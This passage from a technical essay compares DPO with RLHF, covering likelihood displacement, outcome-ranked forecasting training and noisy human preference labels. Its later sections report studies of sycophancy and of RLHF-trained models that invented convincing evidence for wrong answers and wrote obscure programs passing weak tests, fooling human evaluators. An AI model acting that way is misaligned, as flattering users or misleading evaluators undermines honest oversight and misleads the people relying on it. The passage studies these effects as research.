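| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |

The first case is harmless because the model's answer still expresses agreement. In the other two, training on a pair of answers with similar meanings raised the probability of the opposite answer.

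A language model converts the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by how well the token's own vector aligns with it. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, much of what they share cancels in the subtraction. The step then raises the chosen token's score only a little, and tokens whose vectors align with what remains can gain more. If the pair is "No" and "Never", for example, the shared part plausibly includes the negation.

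For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden embeddings across each answer. In two common preference datasets, this score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with refusals as the preferred answers. The model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen answer's probability.

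Pairs ranked by a verifier are likely candidates for displacement because the same model writes both answers, and a right solution may differ from a wrong one by a single digit. Pairing a correct answer with a near miss, such as the program that failed one test of ten, isolates the mistake but may also be most likely to lower the probabilities of both answers. An accurate verifier does not prevent this, because the labels in these experiments were as intended and the loss caused the damage.

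It is also unclear what lowering the rejected answers contributes over a whole training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split each DPO update into the part that raises chosen answers and the part that lowers rejected ones, then measured whether each part moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. On new prompts of the same kind as the training data, the raising part accounted for most of the movement towards those final answers. On prompts from a different dataset, the lowering part at first pushed the model away from its final answers and later pushed it towards them. This suggests that rejected answers may help with generalisation, but the data came from general chat, not from tasks with a verifier.

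### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

The best-known early test of DPO on right and wrong solutions ran into displacement and found a simple remedy. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, on about 7,500 problems from GSM8K. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to every problem, and a program compares each final answer with the key.
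2. The procedure forms ten pairs of a right and a wrong solution per problem. The human-written solution joins the right ones, so that a problem the model never solves can still supply pairs. Problems without a wrong solution drop out. This leaves 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
3. The model trains on these pairs and becomes both the starting point and the reference model for the next round.

The loss adds a likelihood term to DPO:

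loss = DPO loss − α · log π(y_c|x) / |y_c|

Here |y_c| is the length of the chosen solution in tokens, and α is 1. The added term is an ordinary imitation loss on the correct solution. It penalises the policy if that solution becomes less likely, which the DPO loss alone does not do.

| Training | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 55.6% |
| Imitating the human-written solutions | 63.5% |
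| Imitating the model's right solutions only | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO, starting from the model that imitated right solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

Plain DPO and the first round used the same pairs, so the difference of 11.3 percentage points comes from the likelihood term. Training the model to imitate the correct solutions before running DPO did not produce the same gain.

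Changes in the solutions' probabilities during training may explain these results. Plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely. Imitation made them more likely, but it also raised the probability of the rejected ones, because right and wrong solutions to the same problem have much in common. The combined loss raised the probability of the chosen solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones.

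With a perfect verifier and an unrestricted policy, the likelihood term also determines how the policy divides probability among the right answers. Apart from an adjustment for length, the combined loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the distribution of chosen solutions. Imitation alone has the same ideal target but scored 7.9 points lower, so the wrong solutions must help by affecting how a real network learns and generalises.

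The gains shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5. Pang and colleagues used the same problems throughout and think this set an upper limit. For the last two rounds they also raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to get enough wrong solutions from a model that now made fewer mistakes. Fresh samples helped more than extra pairs in the first round, where doubling the number of pairs gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after a second round.

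When the target is finite, replacing the reference model each round multiplies the weights again, so four rounds at one value of β permit as much movement as a single round at a quarter of that value. A second round therefore permits more movement than a larger first round at the same β, in addition to using fresher samples.

On MATH, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 20.8%, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 77.8% to 86.7%. Current models score much higher, but the comparison between losses doesn't depend on the absolute scores. It is less certain how far the comparison generalises, because plain DPO on whole solutions had mixed results in the studies by Lanchantin, Setlur and their colleagues. Razin and colleagues' results on refusals also show that a likelihood term isn't always the best fix.

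### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF?

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a way to optimise the same objective as RLHF. Their claim is a theorem about optimal policies, and outcome labels satisfy some of its premises better than others.

| Premise | Why the argument needs it | With a verifier's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences follow Bradley-Terry | It connects the labels to a reward | True for independent outcomes, with log-odds as the reward |
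| The reward is finite | Otherwise the loss has no minimum | False when the verdict never varies |
| The pairs cover the answers the policy could give | Otherwise the loss leaves some probabilities undetermined | Only sampled answers appear in the pairs |
| The policy can represent any distribution | The optimum must be within reach | Never strictly true of a neural network |
| Both methods use the same reward, β and reference model | They must pursue the same goal | RLVR uses the success rate, not its log-odds |

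Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that if some reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, DPO and RLHF with that reward function share an optimum, even when the preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Both methods then have the same error. Wills and colleagues describe an example. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, so even a larger network can't fit data that break this rule. A majority vote among several metrics can break it by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible with a single numerical score. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses a likelihood for partial rankings to avoid forcing a complete order on the answers. For a single pair, this likelihood reduces to the DPO loss.

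The third premise matters in practice. If three answers start out equally likely and the dataset compares only the first two, the DPO loss fixes only the ratio between those two answers' probabilities. A policy that gives the third answer 99% of the probability can therefore be optimal under this loss. Reinforcement learning would sample the third answer and score it. Likelihood displacement, in which probability shifts to answers outside the compared pairs, can happen for the same reason.

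#### A policy that can't express the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, concentrate on the fourth premise. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so raising one answer's probability changes others. In their example there are three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is the best. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities are proportional to

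e^θ for the first answer, e^(−θ) for the second, and 1 for the third

At θ = 0 all three answers are equally likely, and the average reward is 1. A positive θ makes the first answer more likely and the best one less likely, and a negative θ does the reverse.

Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, and the labels correctly favour the first. To fit these labels, DPO has to increase θ, which also lowers the probability of the best answer. With β = 5 and only these comparisons, θ settles at 0.2 and the average reward falls to 0.94. RLHF with the true reward would decrease θ to about −0.11 and raise the average to 1.04.

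More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because DPO has already fitted the comparisons perfectly. The result depends on which pairs the dataset contains, so the pairing rule matters more than the theory for unrestricted policies suggests. A rule that rarely includes the best answers could cause this failure even if the verifier made no errors.

The objection is sound, but a one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and we can't infer from it how much a model with billions of parameters loses. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that it can fit the labels without distorting the policy as much. AuxDPO consistently beat DPO in their tests on language models, which is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

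#### A reference model that prefers the wrong answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred answer in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model is poor. They argue that DPO then improves the preferred answer's position relative to the reference model, while RLHF optimizes for agreement with human preferences in absolute terms.

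We can check this with the prime-number pair. The reference model gave the right answer a log-probability of −42 and the wrong one −40, so the starting gap was −2. Suppose people prefer the right answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and let β be 1. The optimal RLHF policy adds the reward difference divided by β to the starting gap, giving −2 + 1 = −1. It still gives the wrong answer a higher probability, so the condition fails.

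The average DPO loss over many such labels is lowest when the right answer's lead in implicit reward is also 1, which again puts the right answer 1 behind. The two methods therefore have the same optimum, and it ranks the answers wrongly. The general formula for the RLHF optimum in the paper by Yang and colleagues implies that the two methods' optima match for every starting gap.

With full Bradley-Terry data and an unrestricted policy, the quality of the reference model doesn't affect the equivalence. The objection does show that the two methods can share a bad optimum, because the KL penalty discourages moving away from the reference model's mistakes as well as its strengths. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that the policy must rank the pairs correctly. That may be a better objective, but it differs from the one both methods currently optimize.

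If the right answer wins every time, the two methods give different results, but the difference is the opposite of the one Yang and colleagues fear. Reinforcement learning with a score of 1 or 0 would again stop with the right answer 1 behind. DPO has no finite target, so it would keep raising the right answer relative to the wrong one, and with enough training the right answer would move ahead.

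Yang and colleagues warn that DPO's gradient can become very weak before the model ranks the right answer above the wrong one. At the start of training, the gradient weight is 0.5 for every pair, however poor the reference model is. But if a long right answer starts 50 behind the wrong one in log-probability and β is 0.1, its lead in implicit reward will be 5 by the time the two are equally likely, and the weight will be below 0.01.

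Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that DPO seldom reverses the reference model's ranking of a pair. They checked how often released models gave the preferred answer the higher probability. On one dataset, four well-known models each did so for between 40% and 42% of pairs, although the formula for the ideal policy predicted more than 90% at typical values of β. One of the four, Llama 2's chat model, was trained with RLHF, so the shortfall isn't unique to DPO.

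For tasks with a verifier, how a model ranks one right solution against a wrong one matters less than it seems to. A problem can have thousands of right solutions, each with a tiny probability, and the model's accuracy is the sum of those probabilities. A model may therefore give a long right solution a lower probability than a short wrong one and still solve the problem most of the time.

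## Pairs ranked by events that chance decides

A mathematics verifier scores a correct solution the same way every time, but chance can make a good forecast score worse than a bad one. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and it happens. A forecast of 90% will then score better than the accurate forecast of 30%. When real events rank the answers, some labels will therefore favour the worse forecast, even with correctly recorded outcomes.

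### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of the event is q, a forecast of p has an average score of

E[ (p − o)² ] = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

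The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only if p equals q, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) defines a scoring rule as *strictly proper* if the honest forecast has a better expected score than any other. The logarithmic score, the log of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is strictly proper too.

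Forecasts are *calibrated* if events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting forecasts into bins and averaging the gap between the stated probabilities and the share of events that happened. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 30% of all events happen, a forecaster who always answers 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

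### An experiment with betting questions

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger applied outcome-ranked DPO to forecasts in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025). They collected 12,100 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on questions such as whether Sam Altman would attend the presidential inauguration. The 9,800 training questions resolved between July 1 and December 15, 2024, and the 2,300 test questions between December 25, 2024 and January 23, 2025.

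They trained Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek R1, each with 14 billion parameters. The procedure was as follows:

1. Collect news from 14 days before the question resolved and put a summary in the prompt.
2. Have the model reason and state a probability, then repeat this up to four times until it states a different one.
3. Drop the question if the forecast never changes. This left 9,427 questions with one pair each.
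4. Rank the two answers by |p − o|, the distance between forecast and outcome. If the event didn't happen, 4% beats 8%.
5. Train on the pairs, including the reasoning, using DPO with β = 0.1.

As a control, they repeated the training with the two answers in each pair ranked at random. The table gives the average Brier scores on the test questions:

| Training | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 14B |
|---|---|---|
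| None beyond the released model | 0.221 | 0.212 |
| DPO, ranked at random | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| DPO, ranked by outcome | 0.200 | 0.197 |

GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.196. Both models trained on outcomes did significantly better than their untrained and control versions, and neither differed significantly from GPT-4o.

The control run used the same questions, news and reasoning. If the models had improved only from exposure to more news or from training on their own forecasts, the control would have improved as much. A third of Phi-4's gain also appeared in the control, perhaps because Phi-4 had an earlier knowledge cutoff and learned more from the news. The rest of its gain depended on the correct ranking.

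The control doesn't show what the models learned from that ranking. If most of the events didn't happen, the lower forecast usually won, and a model could improve by lowering all its forecasts. In a later dataset from the same group, 27% of the training events happened. Answering 27% to every question in such a set would give a Brier score of 0.197, as good as the trained DeepSeek model's score here. The share on Polymarket may have been different, but comparing DPO with a simple downward shift of the untrained model's forecasts would be useful.

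Another concern is that the news date depends on when the question resolved, which a real forecaster couldn't know. A question about whether something will happen before July can resolve early if it happens, so an early date can hint that the answer is yes. All versions of a model received the same prompts, but only training on real outcomes could teach a model to use such hints. The researchers' next test set includes only questions whose scheduled closing date had already passed, which reduces this problem.

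### Why an extreme forecast wins more often

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and the model's two forecasts are 5% and 30%.

| Outcome | Chance | Brier score of 5% | Brier score of 30% | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70% | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 5% |
| Yes | 30% | 0.9025 | 0.49 | 30% |
| Average | | 0.27 | 0.21 | 5% in 70% of cases |

The 5% forecast has the worse average score because it scores very badly when the event happens. But the ranking keeps only the order of the scores, so the 5% forecast wins 70% of the time. A forecast of 0% would beat both of them 70% of the time. A forecaster wins the most comparisons by answering 0% when an event's probability is below 50% and 100% when it is above 50%.

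Each question in the experiment had only one label, but a network can learn across thousands of questions which kind of forecast tends to win. The log-odds reward doesn't apply to two forecasts of the same event, but we can still calculate the target for a model that chooses only between 5% and 30%. With β = 0.1, DPO's target multiplies the odds of writing 5% by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. Reinforcement learning with the negative Brier score as the reward and the same β multiplies the odds of writing 30% by about 1.9. Real training may stop far short of DPO's target, but DPO still makes the 5% forecast more likely, while reinforcement learning makes the 30% forecast more likely.

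DPO uses only the order of two forecasts' scores. Squaring two distances doesn't change which is larger, so |p − o| and (p − o)² produce exactly the same pairs. So does every strictly proper scoring rule for yes/no events, because the forecast closer to the known outcome always scores better. Changing the scoring rule therefore can't fix the problem. In the DPO study, Turtel and colleagues write that the Brier score's squared error "naturally mitigates overconfidence", which is true when the score itself is the reward, but not when the score is used only to rank forecasts.

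Forecasting competitions have the same problem if only the best score wins a prize. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance to 80% by her own estimate. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games modelled the other competitors' entries and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. *WOMAC* (2025) adds that noisy outcomes let weaker forecasters "luck into" winning. DPO raises the probability of whatever tends to win, so a language model can end up with extreme forecasts without using such a strategy.

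Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, tested a related case in which they knew the true probabilities. Their model predicted which of 12 possible results would occur when a simulated robot pushed a cube. Each comparison favoured whichever of two results was closer to what happened. The model was accurate at the start, but training with the Bradley-Terry loss moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto results that never occurred in the simulations of that situation. At the same safety threshold, the share of pushes the model wrongly rejected rose from 1.7% to about 13%. More comparisons didn't help, because the distorted probabilities minimised the loss. Training on the same data with a loss that accounted for how the comparisons arose didn't cause the shift.

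This shows that truthful comparisons can spoil accurate probabilities, but here they flattened the probabilities rather than pushing them towards 0% and 100%. The answers in these pairs were possible results, and the model's forecast was its probability of writing each one. In the Polymarket experiment, the model wrote the forecast as a number, and a model that is almost certain to write "30%" can still be perfectly calibrated about the event. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO makes models overconfident, but it is also about the probability of writing an answer, not about forecasts written as numbers.

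### Were the trained models overconfident?

The DPO study gives the share of very good forecasts, with a Brier score below 0.05, and of very bad ones, with a score above 0.5. The model assigned a probability of more than 78% to the actual outcome in the very good forecasts, and more than 71% to the wrong outcome in the very bad ones.

| Share of test questions | Phi-4, untrained | Phi-4, trained | DeepSeek, untrained | DeepSeek, trained |
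|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score below 0.05 | 21.0% | 35.7% | 23.2% | 32.8% |
| Brier score above 0.5 | 7.3% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 8.5% |

The shares of very good and very bad forecasts both rose. This would happen if training pushed the forecasts towards extremes, but also if the models became better at judging the evidence and so made more confident forecasts, some of which failed. In both models, the share of very good forecasts rose about nine times as much as the share of very bad ones, which is roughly the ratio that calibrated forecasts of around 90% would give. The untrained models may also have been too cautious, in which case a push towards extremes would have improved their calibration.

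A calibration curve would settle this. It plots how often events happen against their stated probability. For example, if events forecast at 5% happened 15% of the time, the model would be overconfident.

### The same group moves to reinforcement learning

The group's next paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), used the negative Brier score as the reward. It trained the same DeepSeek model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and included DPO for comparison. The best reinforcement learning method was ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from each reward. ReMax reached a Brier score of 0.197, compared with 0.205 for DPO and 0.214 for the untrained model, though the paper's scores for the same model vary slightly between passages. DPO's calibration error was at least 0.035 higher than ReMax's.

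This result fits the argument about ranking, but the methods also differed in other ways. DPO made four passes over its data, while ReMax used each question once and trained on fresh forecasts. The researchers avoided repeated passes in reinforcement learning because they led to severe overfitting, so overfitting may partly explain why DPO did worse.

Comparing two versions of GRPO isolates the effect of score sizes better. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two answers in a group, the resulting advantages are always +1 and −1, so only the order of the rewards matters. In the 30% example, the 5% forecast would get an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Without the division, its average advantage would be −0.03, and training would correctly favour the 30% forecast.

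The study used groups of four, which preserve some information about the spacing of the scores, but the division still removes the difference between small and large errors across questions. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% were in those ranges. The model trained with standard GRPO gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, although it had written "almost zero" in its reasoning. The two versions otherwise had the same setup, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that discarding score sizes makes extreme forecasts more common. The version without the division sometimes switched languages or wrote gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for this before training on 100,000 more questions, which they had generated automatically.

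The table shows the results on 1,265 test questions. The ReMax row combines seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, untrained | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained models had lower calibration errors than o1, but the market was much more accurate than any of the models. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), the result suggests but doesn't establish that a good reward can partly make up for a model's smaller size.

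In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) replaced betting questions with 5,120 training questions generated from news articles. A language model with access to later news determined the outcomes. The team trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with the logarithmic score as the reward. On 293 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters had a Brier score of 0.211 and a calibration error of 0.191.

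The untrained model barely beat a constant forecast of 50%, so it had a lot of room to improve. Training forecasts ran until January 30, 2025 and test forecasts began on February 1, so some training events may have resolved during the test period, leaking information from that period into training. The study supports training on scored outcomes, but it included no DPO run, so it doesn't show that scores work better than rankings.

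The group then asked how much the choice of score matters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions with each of five strictly proper scoring rules. They left out GRPO's division, because it changes the scale of the score from question to question, and dropped the KL penalty so that only the score affected training.

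| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), with more weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), with most weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

DPO would have received the same pairs under all five rules. Beta(8,8) comes closest to rewarding a forecast only for being on the right side of 50%, and it improved calibration least. The main comparison used one run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

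Many of the researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting systems and so has an interest in good results. The company's page *Prediction Market Betting* reports a Brier score of 0.199 for one of its models and 0.207 for GPT-5 on 251 live Polymarket questions. If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in the DPO study, each average has a standard error of about 0.013, so this lead is weak evidence that the company's model is better.

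Other teams have had some success with similar rewards. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on a verifiable reward matched the calibration of a betting market. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on about 2,000 new questions a day and rewards them once the events resolve. The agents became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

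### Could DPO use the size of the error?

Requiring a minimum margin between the two answers doesn't solve the problem. If the margin applies to |p − o|, the gap between 5% and 30% is 25 percentage points whatever happens, so the 5% forecast still wins 70% of the time. If it applies to the Brier score, the gap is 0.0875 when the event doesn't happen and 0.4125 when it does. A minimum gap of 0.1 would keep the pair only when the event happens, so the 30% forecast would win every kept pair, even if the event's true chance were 1%.

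Averaging over similar questions works better in principle. Suppose ten independent events each have a 30% chance, and one forecaster always answers 5% while another always answers 30%. The 5% forecaster gets the better total score only if at most one event happens, which has a 15% chance. With 50 events, that forecaster's chance of doing better falls to about 2%.

But a DPO pair contains two answers to one question, and averaging scores over many questions requires something that can be used on all of them, such as a reasoning strategy. It's also hard to know which real events have similar chances. Averaging doesn't guarantee honesty either. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar et al., 2024) shows that when a well-informed forecaster is far ahead, moving towards the others' forecasts makes the lead safer. In one example, the informed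 forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a certain way, and the others always answer 50%. Answering 70% wins more often than answering 90%. With 32 events, however, the honest forecaster already wins about 99.9% of the time, so the benefit is tiny.

Another way to reduce the noise is to replace the outcome with an estimate of the event's probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) measures forecasts against market probabilities. If the market probability is 30%, a forecast of 30% always beats one of 5%. But the labels then depend on the bettors' opinions, so the model would also learn their mistakes.

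The most direct remedy is to put the difference between a pair's Brier scores back into the loss, as a weight on that pair. In the 30% example, wins for the 5% forecast would then have a total weight of 0.7 × 0.0875 = 0.06, and wins for the 30% forecast would have 0.3 × 0.4125 = 0.12. Training would favour the better forecast by two to one, although it wins less often.

Witkowski and colleagues solve the competition problem with a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. For two forecasters it works out as

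P(first wins) = ( 1 + S₁ − S₂ ) / 2, where S = 1 − (p − o)²

Averaged over both outcomes, the 30% forecast wins 53% of the time, so the honest forecast is again favored. Instead of picking winners at random, DPO could use these win probabilities directly in the weighted loss described earlier for near-ties. The 30% forecast's ideal lead in implicit reward would be 0.125, twice its lead in average Brier score. When score differences are small, this method has nearly the same target as reinforcement learning on the Brier score with half the β.

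Training the gap in implicit reward to match the score difference, as described earlier for graded metrics, would give the same target as reinforcement learning without that approximation. The target gap is 0.0875 in favour of the 5% forecast when the event doesn't happen, and 0.4125 in favour of the 30% forecast when it does. The average is 0.0625 in favour of the 30% forecast, which equals the difference in expected score. Because single outcomes are noisy, any of these methods may need many questions to learn small differences.

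These corrections seem to be untested on forecasts. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added a calibration term to DPO and lowered calibration error on six datasets, but it dealt with models' confidence in their answers, not forecasts of future events.

It may be simpler to leave DPO unchanged and correct the forecasts afterwards. A developer could use resolved questions to fit a curve that maps each stated probability to the observed frequency, for example by changing 5% to 15%. This works only if the model still distinguishes likely from unlikely events. If it answers 0% both for events with a 10% chance and for events with a 40% chance, no curve can separate them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends comparing this kind of correction with training on a proper score, using the same data, model and compute.

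## What changes when human labels and the reward model go

Forecast labels are noisy because of chance, while human labels are noisy because people disagree about which answer is better and sometimes prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Outcome-ranked DPO uses neither human labels nor the reward model that RLHF fits to them. Removing the labels has different effects from removing the reward model, and a developer can do either alone. Running DPO on human comparisons removes only the reward model, and fitting a reward model to an LLM judge's comparisons removes only the human labels.

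### How often people agree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard and each labeller picks the more popular answer with probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 73% then means p is about 0.84, so a single label would go against the majority view in roughly one pair out of six.

Agreement between annotators varies a lot with the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time, barely above chance, which lowers p to 0.67. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. But the nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) rated answers very similarly, with an average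 correlation of 0.967.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people whether programs were correct. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the programs' actual correctness, so the evaluators shared some of their mistakes. LLM judges may also share mistakes. In *TaP* (2025), they agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, well above the rate for people, but this doesn't show that they were right more often.

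Careful labels are also expensive. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for a judgement that took up to three minutes, and $1 to $9 for judging a program in up to ten minutes. Correct verdicts earned more. At those rates, 10,000 judgements of programs would cost $10,000 to $90,000. Once somebody has written the tests, running them on another 10,000 programs takes only computing time.

### What sways a labeller

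The best-studied bias is a preference for answers that agree with the user, which can teach a model *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used logistic regression to predict the human choice from those features.

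The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out pairs, close to the 72% achieved by a 52-billion-parameter reward model. All else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the labellers also favoured truthful answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and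 Community Alignment collected comparisons from people in five countries.

| Dataset | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The bias is modest overall, and in two of the datasets it is weaker where it would do harm. Chatbot Arena is the exception. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that the bias is strongest when users label the answers to their own prompts, because the labeler then shares the user's misconceptions. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test the conjecture.

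Tone and length can also affect human judgments. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. In another study they cite, a model wrote longer and worse answers after training against a reward model that predicted upvotes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Tone and length don't affect grading with an answer key, which covers only the final answer.

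### Wrong answers that convince people

RLHF might go further and train a model to take advantage of these weaknesses. Wen and colleagues tested this with two models of 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. After PPO training, people approved more of the answers, although the models had barely become more accurate. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong ones:

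| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The story model had learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong choices. The programs had become harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

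These numbers probably overstate the effect of ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the original study's code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The policy saw only the opening of each story, which didn't contain enough information to answer about 87% of the questions. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Training with the general reward model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

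The flaw is still informative, because a reward model without access to the story can't reward correctness and can only reward persuasive arguments. In the notation for outcome metrics, its score did not include z. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

The last row of the table involves no reward model. The researchers had noticed that their evaluators checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they used the two easiest tests as a proxy for human approval. This reward is a weak outcome metric, and training on it also produced programs that fooled people. Replacing human judgement therefore helps only if the replacement checks more than a hurried person would.

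### When the preferred answer is the false one

Labellers who prefer confident answers can also introduce errors directly into DPO's training pairs. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a labeller who prefers a confident statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia to a plain "Canberra". Training on that pair with DPO makes the model more likely to give the false answer.

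Their method, F-DPO, starts from Skywork, a dataset with preference labels from both people and models. GPT-4o-mini marks each answer as factual or not. If the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It also changes the loss for every pair that contrasts a factual answer with a false one:

loss = −log σ( β(Δ − λ) )

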